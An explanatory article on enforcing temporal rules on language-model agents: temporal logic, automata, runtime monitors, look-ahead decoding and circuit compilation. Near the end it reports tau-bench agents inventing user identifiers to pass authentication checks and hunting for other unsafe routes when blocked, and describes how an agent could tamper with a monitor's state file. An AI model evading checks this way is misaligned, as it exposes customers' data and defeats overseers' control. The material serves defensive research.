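# Exact enforcement of temporal rules on language models and agents

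## Rules over time, traces and automata

A temporal rule is a condition on the order, repetition or eventual occurrence of events in a run of a system. "Never open a customer's record before checking the customer's identity" is a temporal rule, and so is "note every access in the log afterwards". Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1970s, first for operating systems and later for robots, planning software and business processes. They now apply them to language models and to agents, which are programs in which a language model's output triggers calls to outside tools, such as a database query or a refund. Instructions in the prompt or penalties in training can make violations rarer, but exact enforcement aims for a mechanism that makes them impossible.

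*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a customer-service policy from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated service conversations. The policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. In one test, a user asks to return a digital camera and supplies an order number. The agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model checks the first one's output against written policies. It immediately called the order-details tool and disclosed the order to a person it had not identified. Looking up an order is routine for such an agent, and it was a violation here only because the agent had not confirmed the user's identity first.

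Reduced to essentials, such an agent performs one event per step, and there are four kinds of event: *auth* (it authenticates the customer), *read* (it reads the customer's record), *log* (it writes an entry in the access log) and *other* (anything else). Two rules bind it:

- Rule A: no *read* before *auth*.
- Rule B: after every *read*, a *log* comes at some later point.

A trace is the finite sequence of events in one run. The trace *auth, read, log* obeys both rules, *read, auth, log* breaks only A, and *auth, read* breaks only B.

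### From tokens to events

A language model does not produce events directly. It produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one at a time. At step t the model computes p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), a probability for each token in its vocabulary given all the tokens so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again, until the model emits a special end token or the run reaches its length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

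p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}).

Enforcing a temporal rule is hard mainly because the rule applies to the finished trace, while the model gives only a distribution over the next token.

One event can take several tokens. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for forcing generated text to obey temporal rules, gives an example in which the word "cat" takes one token and "politician" takes three. A tool call takes more because the model has to write out the tool's name and arguments. Kamath and colleagues describe a loop in which a runtime program parses the model's output for a tool call, executes the call and appends the result to the model's input, after which generation resumes.

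A labelling function must therefore decide which event a stretch of tokens represents. The short event names in the example leave out much of what this involves. The specification that Kamath and colleagues wrote for the camera case counts a lookup by email as authentication only if the lookup succeeded and the user it returned owns the order in question. Without the second condition, a customer who had authenticated honestly could read everybody else's orders. The four event names are enough for the logic, but a program that has to block tokens also faces the problems of matching half-written events to tokens.

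### Writing the rules in temporal logic

The formal language for such rules goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Earlier work on program correctness had mostly dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. Pnueli wanted to cover operating systems, which normally run without halting, and sorted the useful correctness claims into two main kinds. An invariance is a property that holds throughout execution. An eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later. Pnueli's example of an eventuality is a system that eventually grants every request it receives, which has the same form as Rule B.

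Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of this work, describes runs that never end, whereas an agent's run is finite. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives a systematic account of LTLf, the same logic interpreted over finite traces. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has since become the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents may do, with LTLf as the variant for finite plans.

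An LTLf formula starts from event names and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and a few temporal operators. Number the positions of a trace from 0 to *last*. Then, at position i:

- an event name such as *read* holds if the event at i is a *read*;
- X φ ("next φ") holds if i is not the last position and φ holds at i + 1;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j;
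- F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates *true* U φ: φ holds at i or at some later position;
- G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ holds from i through to the last position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. One more abbreviation is useful, the weak until: φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, so that φ holds until ψ does, or else to the end. The two rules become:

- Rule A: ¬*read* W *auth*
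- Rule B: G(*read* → F *log*)

Rule A needs the weak until because the ordinary until requires its second argument to occur. Under ¬*read* U *auth*, a run in which the customer only asks about opening hours, and the agent rightly never authenticates anyone, would count as a violation. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that supervises agents' tool calls, uses the same weak form for a travel agent that may not book a trip before checking its distance. Both rules are instances of standard patterns in Declare, a language for modelling business processes. Rule A is an instance of "precedence" and Rule B of "response", as listed in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014).

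### What changes when the trace ends

The same formula can mean different things on finite and infinite traces. For example, G F *log* means "at every point, a *log* is happening now or still lies ahead". On an infinite trace, this requires infinitely many *log* events, which is a sensible way to require that logging never stops. On a finite trace, the condition also applies at the last position, which has no later events. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the formula then requires only that the final event be a *log*. The trace *other, other, other, log* satisfies it, and *log, log, log, other* does not. F G *log*, which on infinite traces means that every event from some point on is a *log*, also requires only a final *log* on finite traces. Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *LTLZinc*, a generator of test problems for temporal reasoning, warn that formulas about recurring events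 are especially likely to have unexpected meanings on finite traces.

Some sets of rules can be satisfied by an infinite trace but not by a finite one. For example, suppose a *read* must occur at least once, a *log* must follow every *read*, and a *read* must follow every *log*. The endless alternation *read, log, read, log, …* satisfies all three rules, but no finite trace does, because whichever of the two events comes last is not followed by the other. De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form to show how much the infinite and finite readings differ, and they found that published work had blurred the two. They used a model checker, a program that tests formulas exhaustively, to see which Declare patterns keep their meaning on finite traces. All did except one, which is meant to keep two tasks from occurring directly after each other. Its formula uses "next", which fails at the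 last position, so it also forbids the first task from ending a run, a side effect that no informal description of the pattern had mentioned. Precedence and response keep their meaning, so Rules A and B can be taken from the older literature unchanged.

### From formulas to an automaton

A formula defines which complete traces are acceptable. To supervise a run in progress, a program must track the run's status after each event, which it can do with a finite automaton. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, an alphabet of events, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and event. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after the last event. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several next states for the same state and event, and accepts a trace if at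 least one possible path ends in an accepting state.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The usual method converts the formula to an NFA and then to a DFA. In the worst case, the DFA's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) notes that it is often quite small in practice. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a DFA can check that a trace has an even number of events, which no LTLf formula can express. A method that works from automata therefore covers more rules than one limited to LTLf.

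For Rules A and B, the automaton is small enough to build by hand. The easiest way is progression, which some of the most advanced construction tools also use. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes progression as computing, after each event, the obligation that remains for the rest of the trace. Each distinct remaining obligation becomes a state in the automaton.

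The automaton starts in q0, where both rules apply. It stays there on *other* or *log*. An *auth* satisfies Rule A permanently and leads to q1, where only Rule B remains. A *read* in q0 breaks Rule A and leads to q3, where the remaining formula is *false*. No continuation can satisfy that formula, so every event in q3 leads back to q3. In q1, the events *auth*, *log* and *other* change nothing, while a *read* adds the requirement F *log* to Rule B and leads to q2. In q2, a *log* satisfies this requirement and leads back to q1, and every event except *log* leaves the automaton in q2.

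| State | Situation | *auth* | *read* | *log* | *other* | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | not authenticated | q1 | q3 | q0 | q0 | yes |
| q1 | authenticated, nothing due | q1 | q2 | q1 | q1 | yes |
| q2 | a *log* is due | q2 | q2 | q1 | q2 | no |
| q3 | dead | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 | no |

Building one automaton per rule and running them side by side gives the same result with more bookkeeping. Rule A needs three states and Rule B two, which makes six combinations. One never arises, because a *log* cannot be due before authentication unless Rule A is already broken. The two combinations in which Rule A is broken merge into q3.

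On the trace *other, auth, read, other, log*, the automaton starts in q0, moves through q0, q1, q2, q2 and q1, and accepts. On the trace *log, read, auth, log*, it starts in q0, moves through q0, q3, q3 and q3, and rejects. The second event is a read before authentication, and neither the later authentication nor the final log entry can undo that violation.

In the table, a second *read* in q2 leads back to q2, so a single *log* satisfies Rule B for any number of earlier reads. Requiring one entry per read takes a different rule, such as Declare's "alternate response" pattern, G(*read* → X(¬*read* U *log*)), which forbids a new *read* until the previous one has its *log*. A finite automaton cannot enforce a rule that lets any number of reads accumulate and then requires an equal number of entries, because it cannot keep an unlimited count.

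### Rules broken at a moment and rules judged at the end

Both q2 and q3 are non-accepting, but a run in q2 can still reach an accepting state. Winkler and colleagues sort the states of such an automaton into four verdicts by checking which states can reach which others. After a given trace, a rule may be permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. In q0 and q1 the two rules together are currently satisfied, because later events could still violate them. In q2 they are currently violated, and in q3 they are permanently violated. This makes q3 a dead state, meaning that no accepting state is reachable from it. The two rules together are never permanently satisfied, because another *read* can always make another *log* due. Rule A alone would be permanently satisfied after a single *auth*.

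Rule A and Rule B differ in how they can fail. A run violates Rule A at its first unauthenticated *read*, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one whose violations all have this form, which is a much narrower meaning than "safety" has in everyday speech. Rule B is a liveness property, meaning that every partial run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it, in this case by adding one more *log*. The paper also proves that every property of infinite runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that the word "liveness" is awkward for finite traces, because it often denotes properties that no finite run can settle. The end of a finite trace does settle Rule B, so "eventual rule" is a plainer name for a rule of this kind.

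In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compile LTLf rules for tool-using agents into DFAs and use each DFA both to block actions during a run and to grade recorded runs afterwards. They prove that the two uses agree for safety rules if the rule's assumptions about the environment hold: a finished run fails the grading exactly when some action in it would have triggered the block. The two uses can disagree for a rule of the form G(*trigger* → F *response*). No single action makes the violation permanent, so the DFA never blocks an action, and the run fails the grading only if the session ends with the response still missing.

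One remedy is to treat stopping as an action. In the system of Anand and colleagues, the agent ends a run by calling *done*, and the supervisor blocks that call while an obligation is open. In the example, the agent may then stop in q0 or q1 but not in q2, so a violation of Rule B becomes an identifiable event. This still does not guarantee a *log*, because an agent in q2 can keep choosing *other* for as long as the run lasts. De Giacomo and colleagues, who use such an automaton to determine the permitted next steps, have to assume that no run stays in a loop forever. Without that assumption or a fixed limit on the number of steps, the run may never end, and blocking *done* guarantees only that it will not end with a *log* missing.

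## What it means to enforce a rule exactly

Researchers and software vendors use the word "guarantee" for at least four different claims about a rule:

- No violations: no finished output of the system breaks the rule.
- Valid completion: every run finishes within its budget, the maximum number of steps or tokens it may take, and its output obeys the rule.
- Conditional distribution: the outputs follow p(x | rule), which is the model's own distribution restricted to rule-obeying outputs and rescaled.
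- Intended meaning: the written rule captures what its author wanted.

Let p(rule) be the total probability that the model gives to all outputs that obey the rule. The third claim then means that p(x | rule) = p(x) / p(rule) if the output x obeys the rule, and 0 if it does not. Enforcement removes the outputs that break the rule and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest the same, so if one of the remaining outputs was twice as likely as another before enforcement, it still is afterwards. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes this distribution as the target that a good enforcement method should sample from.

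### How the four claims come apart

Valid completion and the conditional distribution both imply that there are no violations. Few other implications hold, as the customer-service agent shows.

A supervisor that blocks every step into q3, and blocks *done* in q2, prevents violations but does not guarantee a valid finish, because the agent can keep choosing *other* until the budget runs out. The agent has then read a customer's record without logging it, even though no finished output breaks the rule. Dang and colleagues describe the same problem in JSON, a common text format for structured data, where a decoder keeps opening new braces. Each brace is legal because closing braces could still follow, but the text is broken when it hits the length limit. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports that, under tight token limits, a mask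 that checked only the format produced 3 valid JSON outputs out of 90, while a mask that also checked whether a valid ending still fitted produced 90 out of 90.

Valid completion can hold while the conditional distribution fails. Say the agent has authenticated the customer and has exactly two events left. The model chooses *read* or *other* with probability 0.5 each. After *read* it chooses *log* with probability 0.1 and *other* with 0.9, and after *other* it always chooses *other* again. Three traces are possible:

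| Remaining events | Model alone | p(x given the rule) | Masked step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *read, log* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| *other, other* | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| *read, other* | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

A mask that works one event at a time permits *read*, because a *log* can follow, and then permits only *log*. Every run is valid, but the agent now reads the record in half of all runs, compared with about one in eleven under p(x | rule). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking produces only valid outputs but does not, in general, produce the same distribution as conditioning.

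Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the unmodified model and discards those that break the rule. The outputs it keeps follow p(x | rule) exactly, but it may not find any. If each output has a one-in-a-thousand chance of satisfying the rule, a thousand attempts will all fail with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

All three claims can hold for a rule that doesn't do what its author intended. Rule B is an example if its author wanted a separate *log* for every *read*. A developer can also write the right rule but only put it in the prompt, where nothing stops the model from breaking it.

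Vendors' documentation shows the same differences in commercial products. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature that makes a model answer in a format the developer sets in advance, called a schema. Anthropic writes that the feature guarantees "schema-compliant responses", but lists three cases in which an output may not match the schema. A response may break off when it reaches the token limit, which is a failure of valid completion. A value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation and no error message, which is a plain violation. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announced a similar feature, adds a case that falls under intended meaning, in which the format is perfect but a value inside it is wrong, for instance because of a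 calculation error.

### Why a training penalty gives no guarantee

Instead of constraining outputs, a developer can train the model to obey. The usual way is to add a penalty to the training objective, such as the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. The argument that no such penalty can rule out violations starts from the way a language model computes probabilities. For each token v in the vocabulary, the network produces a score ℓ_v, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

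p(v | text so far) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_w exp(ℓ_w).

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token gets a positive probability. Training changes the scores but leaves them finite. If the penalty pushes a forbidden token's score 20 points below that of the best alternative, the forbidden token is still about two billionths as likely as the alternative. Only a score of minus infinity would remove it. (On a real computer a very small probability can round to zero, but the rounding has no connection with the rule.)

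Softmax gives every token a positive probability, and ordinary sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. A text that breaks the rule is a finite sequence of tokens, so its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. For any single prompt, then, if some text that fits the budget breaks the rule, the model can produce it. The semantic loss is zero only when the probability of obeying the rule is exactly 1, so it cannot reach zero with softmax and ordinary sampling if such a text exists.

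The probability of a violation can still be large in use, where prompts differ from those in training. A penalty lowers the average violation rate over the training prompts but puts no ceiling on the rate for other prompts. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves a stronger result within a theoretical framework for prompting. If a behaviour has any positive probability, some prompts bring it out, and the probability rises with the length of the prompt. Training that weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it therefore leaves the model open to an adversary who can choose the prompt. The theorem depends on the framework's assumptions, and it does not show how easy such prompts are to find for a particular model and rule.

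Training still helps. On OpenAI's benchmark of complex schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40%, while a newer one that OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas scored 93%. OpenAI judged this still too unreliable for developers, and reached 100% on the benchmark by also masking invalid tokens.

### Two objections

One objection is that many systems do not sample from the full distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines them. Tokens outside the set get probability zero, as they would under a mask. Training could therefore make violations impossible, rather than just rare, by pushing every violating token out of the set.

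That is true for a given prompt, but the cut-off depends on rank or probability, not on the rule. If an unauthenticated agent gives *read* a probability of 0.6 and *auth* 0.3, greedy decoding breaks Rule A every time, while ordinary sampling would sometimes obey it. Truncation would guarantee compliance only if violating tokens fell outside the set after every possible prompt and partial output, and training offers no proof of that. Truncation can also remove the tokens that the rule needs. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for a number between 0 and 1. They kept the 200 most probable tokens at each step and then masked those that did not fit the number format. After "0.7", for example, none of the 200 fitted, not even the end token, and generation failed. This happened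 with a probability of about 43%.

The other objection is that some positive risks are small enough to accept. Engineers accept small risks everywhere, and one violation in a billion runs may be as good as none. Whether the risk for a run is small depends on how many chances there are for a violation. With an independent 1% risk at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly calculates that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. To keep the risk for a 100-step run at 1%, the risk per step has to be about 0.01%.

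Real errors are not independent, and the dependence can work in either direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of calls to software services, found that the model gpt-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%, partly because the grading of chains skipped some intermediate checks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the reverse pattern within long runs, where mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Both papers measured task mistakes, which an agent can recover from, rather than rule violations such as an unauthenticated read, which it cannot undo. The 63% figure assumes independence, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. Without any assumption about dependence, a 1% risk at each of 100 steps implies only that the risk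 for the whole run is between 1% and 100%.

Very small risks are also hard to confirm. If runs are independent, a developer needs about three million runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats test sets of billions of queries as infeasible and extrapolates from smaller ones, which works as long as future queries resemble past ones. An attacker who chooses the queries breaks that condition. So the objection holds for violations that do little harm or are easy to repair, in settings where nobody is trying to cause them. It is much weaker for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per run and takes instructions from strangers.

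### What a monitor can enforce

If training cannot rule out violations, some other component has to. Computer security has a theory of what such a component can achieve. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that watch a program step by step, and halt it when it is about to break a policy, can enforce only safety properties.

The proof derives three conditions on the policy from the limits of such a monitor. The monitor observes only one run, so each run must satisfy or violate the policy on its own. It cannot observe future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

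Schneider specified such policies with security automata. The monitor feeds each step to the automaton before the program carries it out. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program proceeds. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. One of his examples is a two-state automaton that forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor enforces Rule A the same way, halting the agent when it attempts a *read* while the automaton is in q0.

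A halting monitor cannot enforce Rule B exactly. If the monitor allows a *read* in q1, the agent may stop before writing the log entry. If it halts the agent at the *read*, it also cuts off runs in which the entry would have followed. Schneider gives a similar example of a shop that takes a customer's money. After payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because the shop can stay idle. The monitor could ensure that Rule B holds by forbidding all reads, but that is a much stricter rule. Schneider warned that stricter policies may exclude acceptable runs, and that in the limit they forbid everything.

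Even some safety properties cannot be enforced. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because a violation cannot be undone once the wait passes ten seconds. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. The same limit counted in execution steps is enforceable, because the monitor can stop the program from taking steps. Later work separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) connects this work to language-model agents.

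Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor more power. Their edit automata can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. They also stated that a good monitor must be sound, meaning that the externally visible actions always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that runs which already obey the policy come out unchanged or at least equivalent. Forbidding all reads, for example, is sound but not transparent, because it also alters runs that already obey the policy.

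Their main technique is to hold actions back. On the trace *auth, read, other, log*, an edit automaton for Rule B releases *auth* at once. It withholds *read* and *other* but lets the program continue as if both had gone through. When *log* arrives, it releases all three in order. If the program stops before the *log*, only *auth* has taken effect, which is a valid trace. For finite runs, this works for every property that the monitor can compute and that the empty run satisfies. For infinite runs, Ligatti and colleagues show that it works for "renewal" properties, where a valid infinite run has infinitely many valid beginnings and an invalid one has only finitely many. Rule B is a renewal property because a valid infinite run either reaches a point where every *read* has been logged again and again, or eventually has no more reads. In an invalid run, some *read* is never logged, so no beginning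 that includes that *read* is valid. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

Holding back an action is a problem when the agent needs its result to continue. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. A *read* is similar, because the agent usually needs the record's contents to decide what to do next. Insertion is often more practical. When the agent calls *done* in q2, the monitor can write the log entry itself if it has the necessary access and information. Ligatti and colleagues also mention actions that a monitor cannot insert because it lacks a secret key.

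Both kinds of monitor judge one run at a time, so neither can ensure that outputs follow the conditional distribution p(x | rule). That depends on how often each possible output occurs, which can't be determined from a single run. Ligatti and colleagues mention a policy of the same type that requires the cryptographic keys used across all runs to be uniformly distributed.

### Why a decoder can look ahead

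Schneider excluded from his analysis mechanisms that have information about future execution. He remarked that such information "gives power to an enforcement mechanism" but left open how much. A decoder, the program that picks tokens from the model's distribution, has this kind of information. Because it chooses the next step and all later ones itself, instead of checking steps proposed by an unknown program, it can compute in advance which endings remain possible.

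Let d(s) be the smallest number of events that lead from state s to an accepting state, calculated by working backwards from the accepting states. For Rules A and B, d is 0 in q0 and q1, 1 in q2 and infinite in q3. The decoder permits an event only if the resulting state s satisfies d(s) ≤ r, where r is the number of events left in the budget after this one, and it permits *done* only in an accepting state. With one event left in q1, the decoder blocks a *read* because it would lead to q2 with no events left. With one event left in q2, it permits only *log*. With two left in q2, it permits any event, since the log entry can still be written in the next step.

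This rule never leads to a dead end. Suppose the distance to acceptance, d(s), is at most the remaining budget, r. If s is accepting, the run may stop. Otherwise, some event leads to a state one step closer to acceptance, and both d(s) and r fall by one. When the budget reaches zero, d(s) must also be zero, so the run ends in an accepting state. Softmax defeats the penalty but helps here, because it gives every permitted token positive probability. The decoder can therefore always draw one, provided that no top-k cut-off has removed it first.

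Without a budget, every unfinished trace can still satisfy Rule B later. With a budget of n events, a *read* that has no *log* by event n is a final violation, so the eventual rule becomes a safety property. Schneider similarly turned an eventual rule into a safety property by counting waiting time in steps. Asadulaev proves that the corresponding mask on tokens gives a valid output under every budget that allows one, for any model and any sampling method, and that any less restrictive mask fails to do so. Because a *log* call may take thirty tokens, d has to count all of them. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) has a parallel result for supervisors of agents. A safe supervisor that never blocks the way to completion exists only if the starting state meets a certain condition, and when such a supervisor exists, there is a most permissive one.

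Looking ahead works because the agent itself outputs *log*. If another service writes the entry and may fail, the decoder can force only the agent's request for it.

### What every guarantee assumes

The proofs above take four things for granted, and a violation can enter through any of them.

The automaton must accept exactly the traces that the written rule allows. *Tether* (2026), a system that monitors agents, needed 24 rules and many exceptions for its benchmark policy, and describes policies of this size as error-prone. It therefore has a language model search for a machine-checked proof that the policy never permits a given bad state, or for a counterexample. The enforced rule can also differ from the written one without anybody making a mistake. Anthropic's schemas do not support a lower bound on a number, so the company's software tools send a field with a minimum of 100 as a plain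 integer and move the bound into the field's description. The mask then enforces a weaker rule than the developer wrote, and only the tools that check the output after generation catch a value of 50.

The labels must be correct, because an automaton tracks labelled events rather than what really happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that agents on τ-bench invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. If the labelling function counts such a call as *auth*, the automaton moves to q1 and permits the *read*, and the trace obeys Rule A even though the identifier was invented.

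The budget must be at least d for the starting state, counted in tokens. *ABS* (2025), a search method for LTLf rules, explicitly assumes this in its analysis. If the budget is smaller, no valid output fits within it and the decoder can only report an error.

Finally, the monitor must cover every channel. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending messages holds only if the monitor covers every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that may run shell commands can often open the customer database without calling the official tool, and the τ-bench agents did look for other unsafe routes once the direct one was blocked. Schneider also required that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor. An agent that can edit the file storing the automaton's current state can set that state to q1 without authenticating anyone.

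## Compiling a rule into a circuit, and what compilation costs

The formula for the conditional distribution, p(x | rule) = p(x) / p(rule), divides by the total probability of all outputs that obey the rule. Listing those outputs and adding up their probabilities works only for very short traces. With four kinds of event, there are 64 possible traces of three events and about 1.1 trillion of twenty.

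Computing such a sum is called weighted model counting. A "model" here is an assignment of values that makes a formula true, not a language model, and its weight is its probability. If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of models.

A program can avoid the listing by first translating the rule into a suitable circuit. With this technique, called knowledge compilation, the program does the slow work once and can then answer questions about the rule quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms of circuit by how compact they are and by which questions a program can use them to answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

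### When sums and products give the right probability

A logical circuit is a graph of gates without loops. Each leaf is a variable or its negation, each inner node is an AND gate or an OR gate, and the size of the circuit is its number of connections. To compute a probability, a program puts each leaf's probability at that leaf, multiplies at the AND gates and adds at the OR gates. Three properties of the circuit decide whether the number at the top is right:

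- Decomposable: the inputs of every AND gate have no variables in common.
- Deterministic: the inputs of every OR gate exclude one another, so at most one of them is true at a time.
- Smooth: the inputs of every OR gate mention the same variables.

Suppose A and B are independent variables, each true with probability 0.5. Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the inputs are independent, so the circuit "A AND A", which is not decomposable, gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. Adding probabilities at an OR gate is correct only if the inputs exclude one another, so "A OR B", which is not deterministic, gives 1 instead of 0.75. The circuit "A OR (¬A AND B)" is equivalent to "A OR B" but is decomposable and deterministic, and it gives the correct 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

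Smoothness matters for counting. With weight 1 at every leaf, "A OR (¬A AND B)" gives 1 + 1 = 2, but the formula has three solutions. The branch A does not mention B, so it counts as one solution even though B can be true or false there. Replacing that branch with "A AND (B OR ¬B)" gives the correct count, 2 + 1 = 3. With probabilities as weights, the missing factor is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so leaving it out does not change the result. Any circuit can be made smooth in polynomial time without losing decomposability or determinism. According to Darwiche and Marquis, decomposability is hard to ensure, and adding determinism to it is also hard.

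The calculation uses each connection once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) compute the semantic loss this way in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*. They write that compiling does not remove the underlying difficulty, because in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula, but that in practice formulas usually have enough repeated structure to keep the circuit to a manageable size.

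### An unrolled automaton as a circuit

To turn a temporal rule's DFA into a circuit for traces of n events, a program copies the states once for each step from 0 to n. The node (q, t) represents the statement "the first t events lead to state q". It is an OR gate with one input for every transition into q. For a transition from state s on event e, the input is an AND gate that joins the node (s, t − 1) to the leaf "event t is e". An OR gate at the top joins the nodes for the accepting states at step n.

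This circuit has all three properties:

- It is decomposable because (s, t − 1) concerns only the events before t, while the leaf concerns only event t.
- It is deterministic because a DFA takes each trace along exactly one path, so no trace can make two inputs of an OR gate true.
- It is smooth because every input of (q, t) mentions exactly the events from 1 to t.

Each step needs one AND gate for every pair of state and event, so a circuit for n steps has a size of roughly n × states × events. Rules A and B have four states and four events, which makes 16 AND gates per step. Twenty steps need 320 AND gates, while listing every possible trace of that length would mean listing 1.1 trillion.

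Now suppose that the agent performs three events and that each is, independently of the others, *auth* with probability 0.3, *read* with 0.4, *log* with 0.2 and *other* with 0.1. The run starts in q0, and each row of the table follows from the one above it:

| After step | q0 (not authenticated) | q1 (nothing due) | q2 (*log* due) | q3 (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
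| 2 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.213 | 0.204 | 0.556 |

For example, a run can reach q1 at step 3 in three ways: from q0 by *auth*, from q1 by anything except *read*, and from q2 by *log*. The total probability is 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.213. The accepting states are q0 and q1, so a run satisfies both rules with probability 0.027 + 0.213 = 0.24. The other 76% of runs break a rule. In 55.6% of all runs, the agent reads a record before authenticating, and another 20.4% stop with a log entry missing.

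The example is small enough to check by hand. A trace of three events obeys both rules only if it contains no *read* (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or is *auth, read, log* (probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024). The sum is again 0.24. With weight 1 at every leaf, the same circuit returns 28, the number of valid traces among the 64 possible.

The event probabilities can change from step to step without any change to the circuit. They can also depend on the previous event if the circuit has a separate node for each combination of state and last event, which raises the number of nodes per step from four to at most 16.

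A circuit over tokens has a much larger alphabet, since a language model's vocabulary can contain over 100,000 tokens. Dang and colleagues reduce the number of edges by grouping all tokens that lead from one state to the same next state into a single edge. In the example, *auth*, *log* and *other* all lead from q1 back to q1, so one edge with probability 0.6 replaces three.

### From a short formula to a large automaton

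Rules A and B compile into a tiny circuit because their DFA has only four states. In general, building the DFA takes most of the computation. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) traces the doubly exponential worst case to two steps. First, translating an LTLf formula into an NFA can produce a number of states exponential in the formula's length. Second, the subset construction converts the NFA into a DFA, in which each state is the set of all NFA states that the same events could lead to. An NFA with m states can therefore produce a DFA with up to 2^m states. If a formula of length k produces 2^k NFA states, the DFA can have up to 2^(2^k), which is about 4.3 billion for k = 5.

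Some work on constrained decoding mentions only one exponential, which can be correct if the rules start in a notation other than LTLf. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) starts from regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. A regular expression with k symbols has an NFA with k + 1 states, so only the conversion to a DFA can be exponential. For rules in LTLf, the worst case is doubly exponential.

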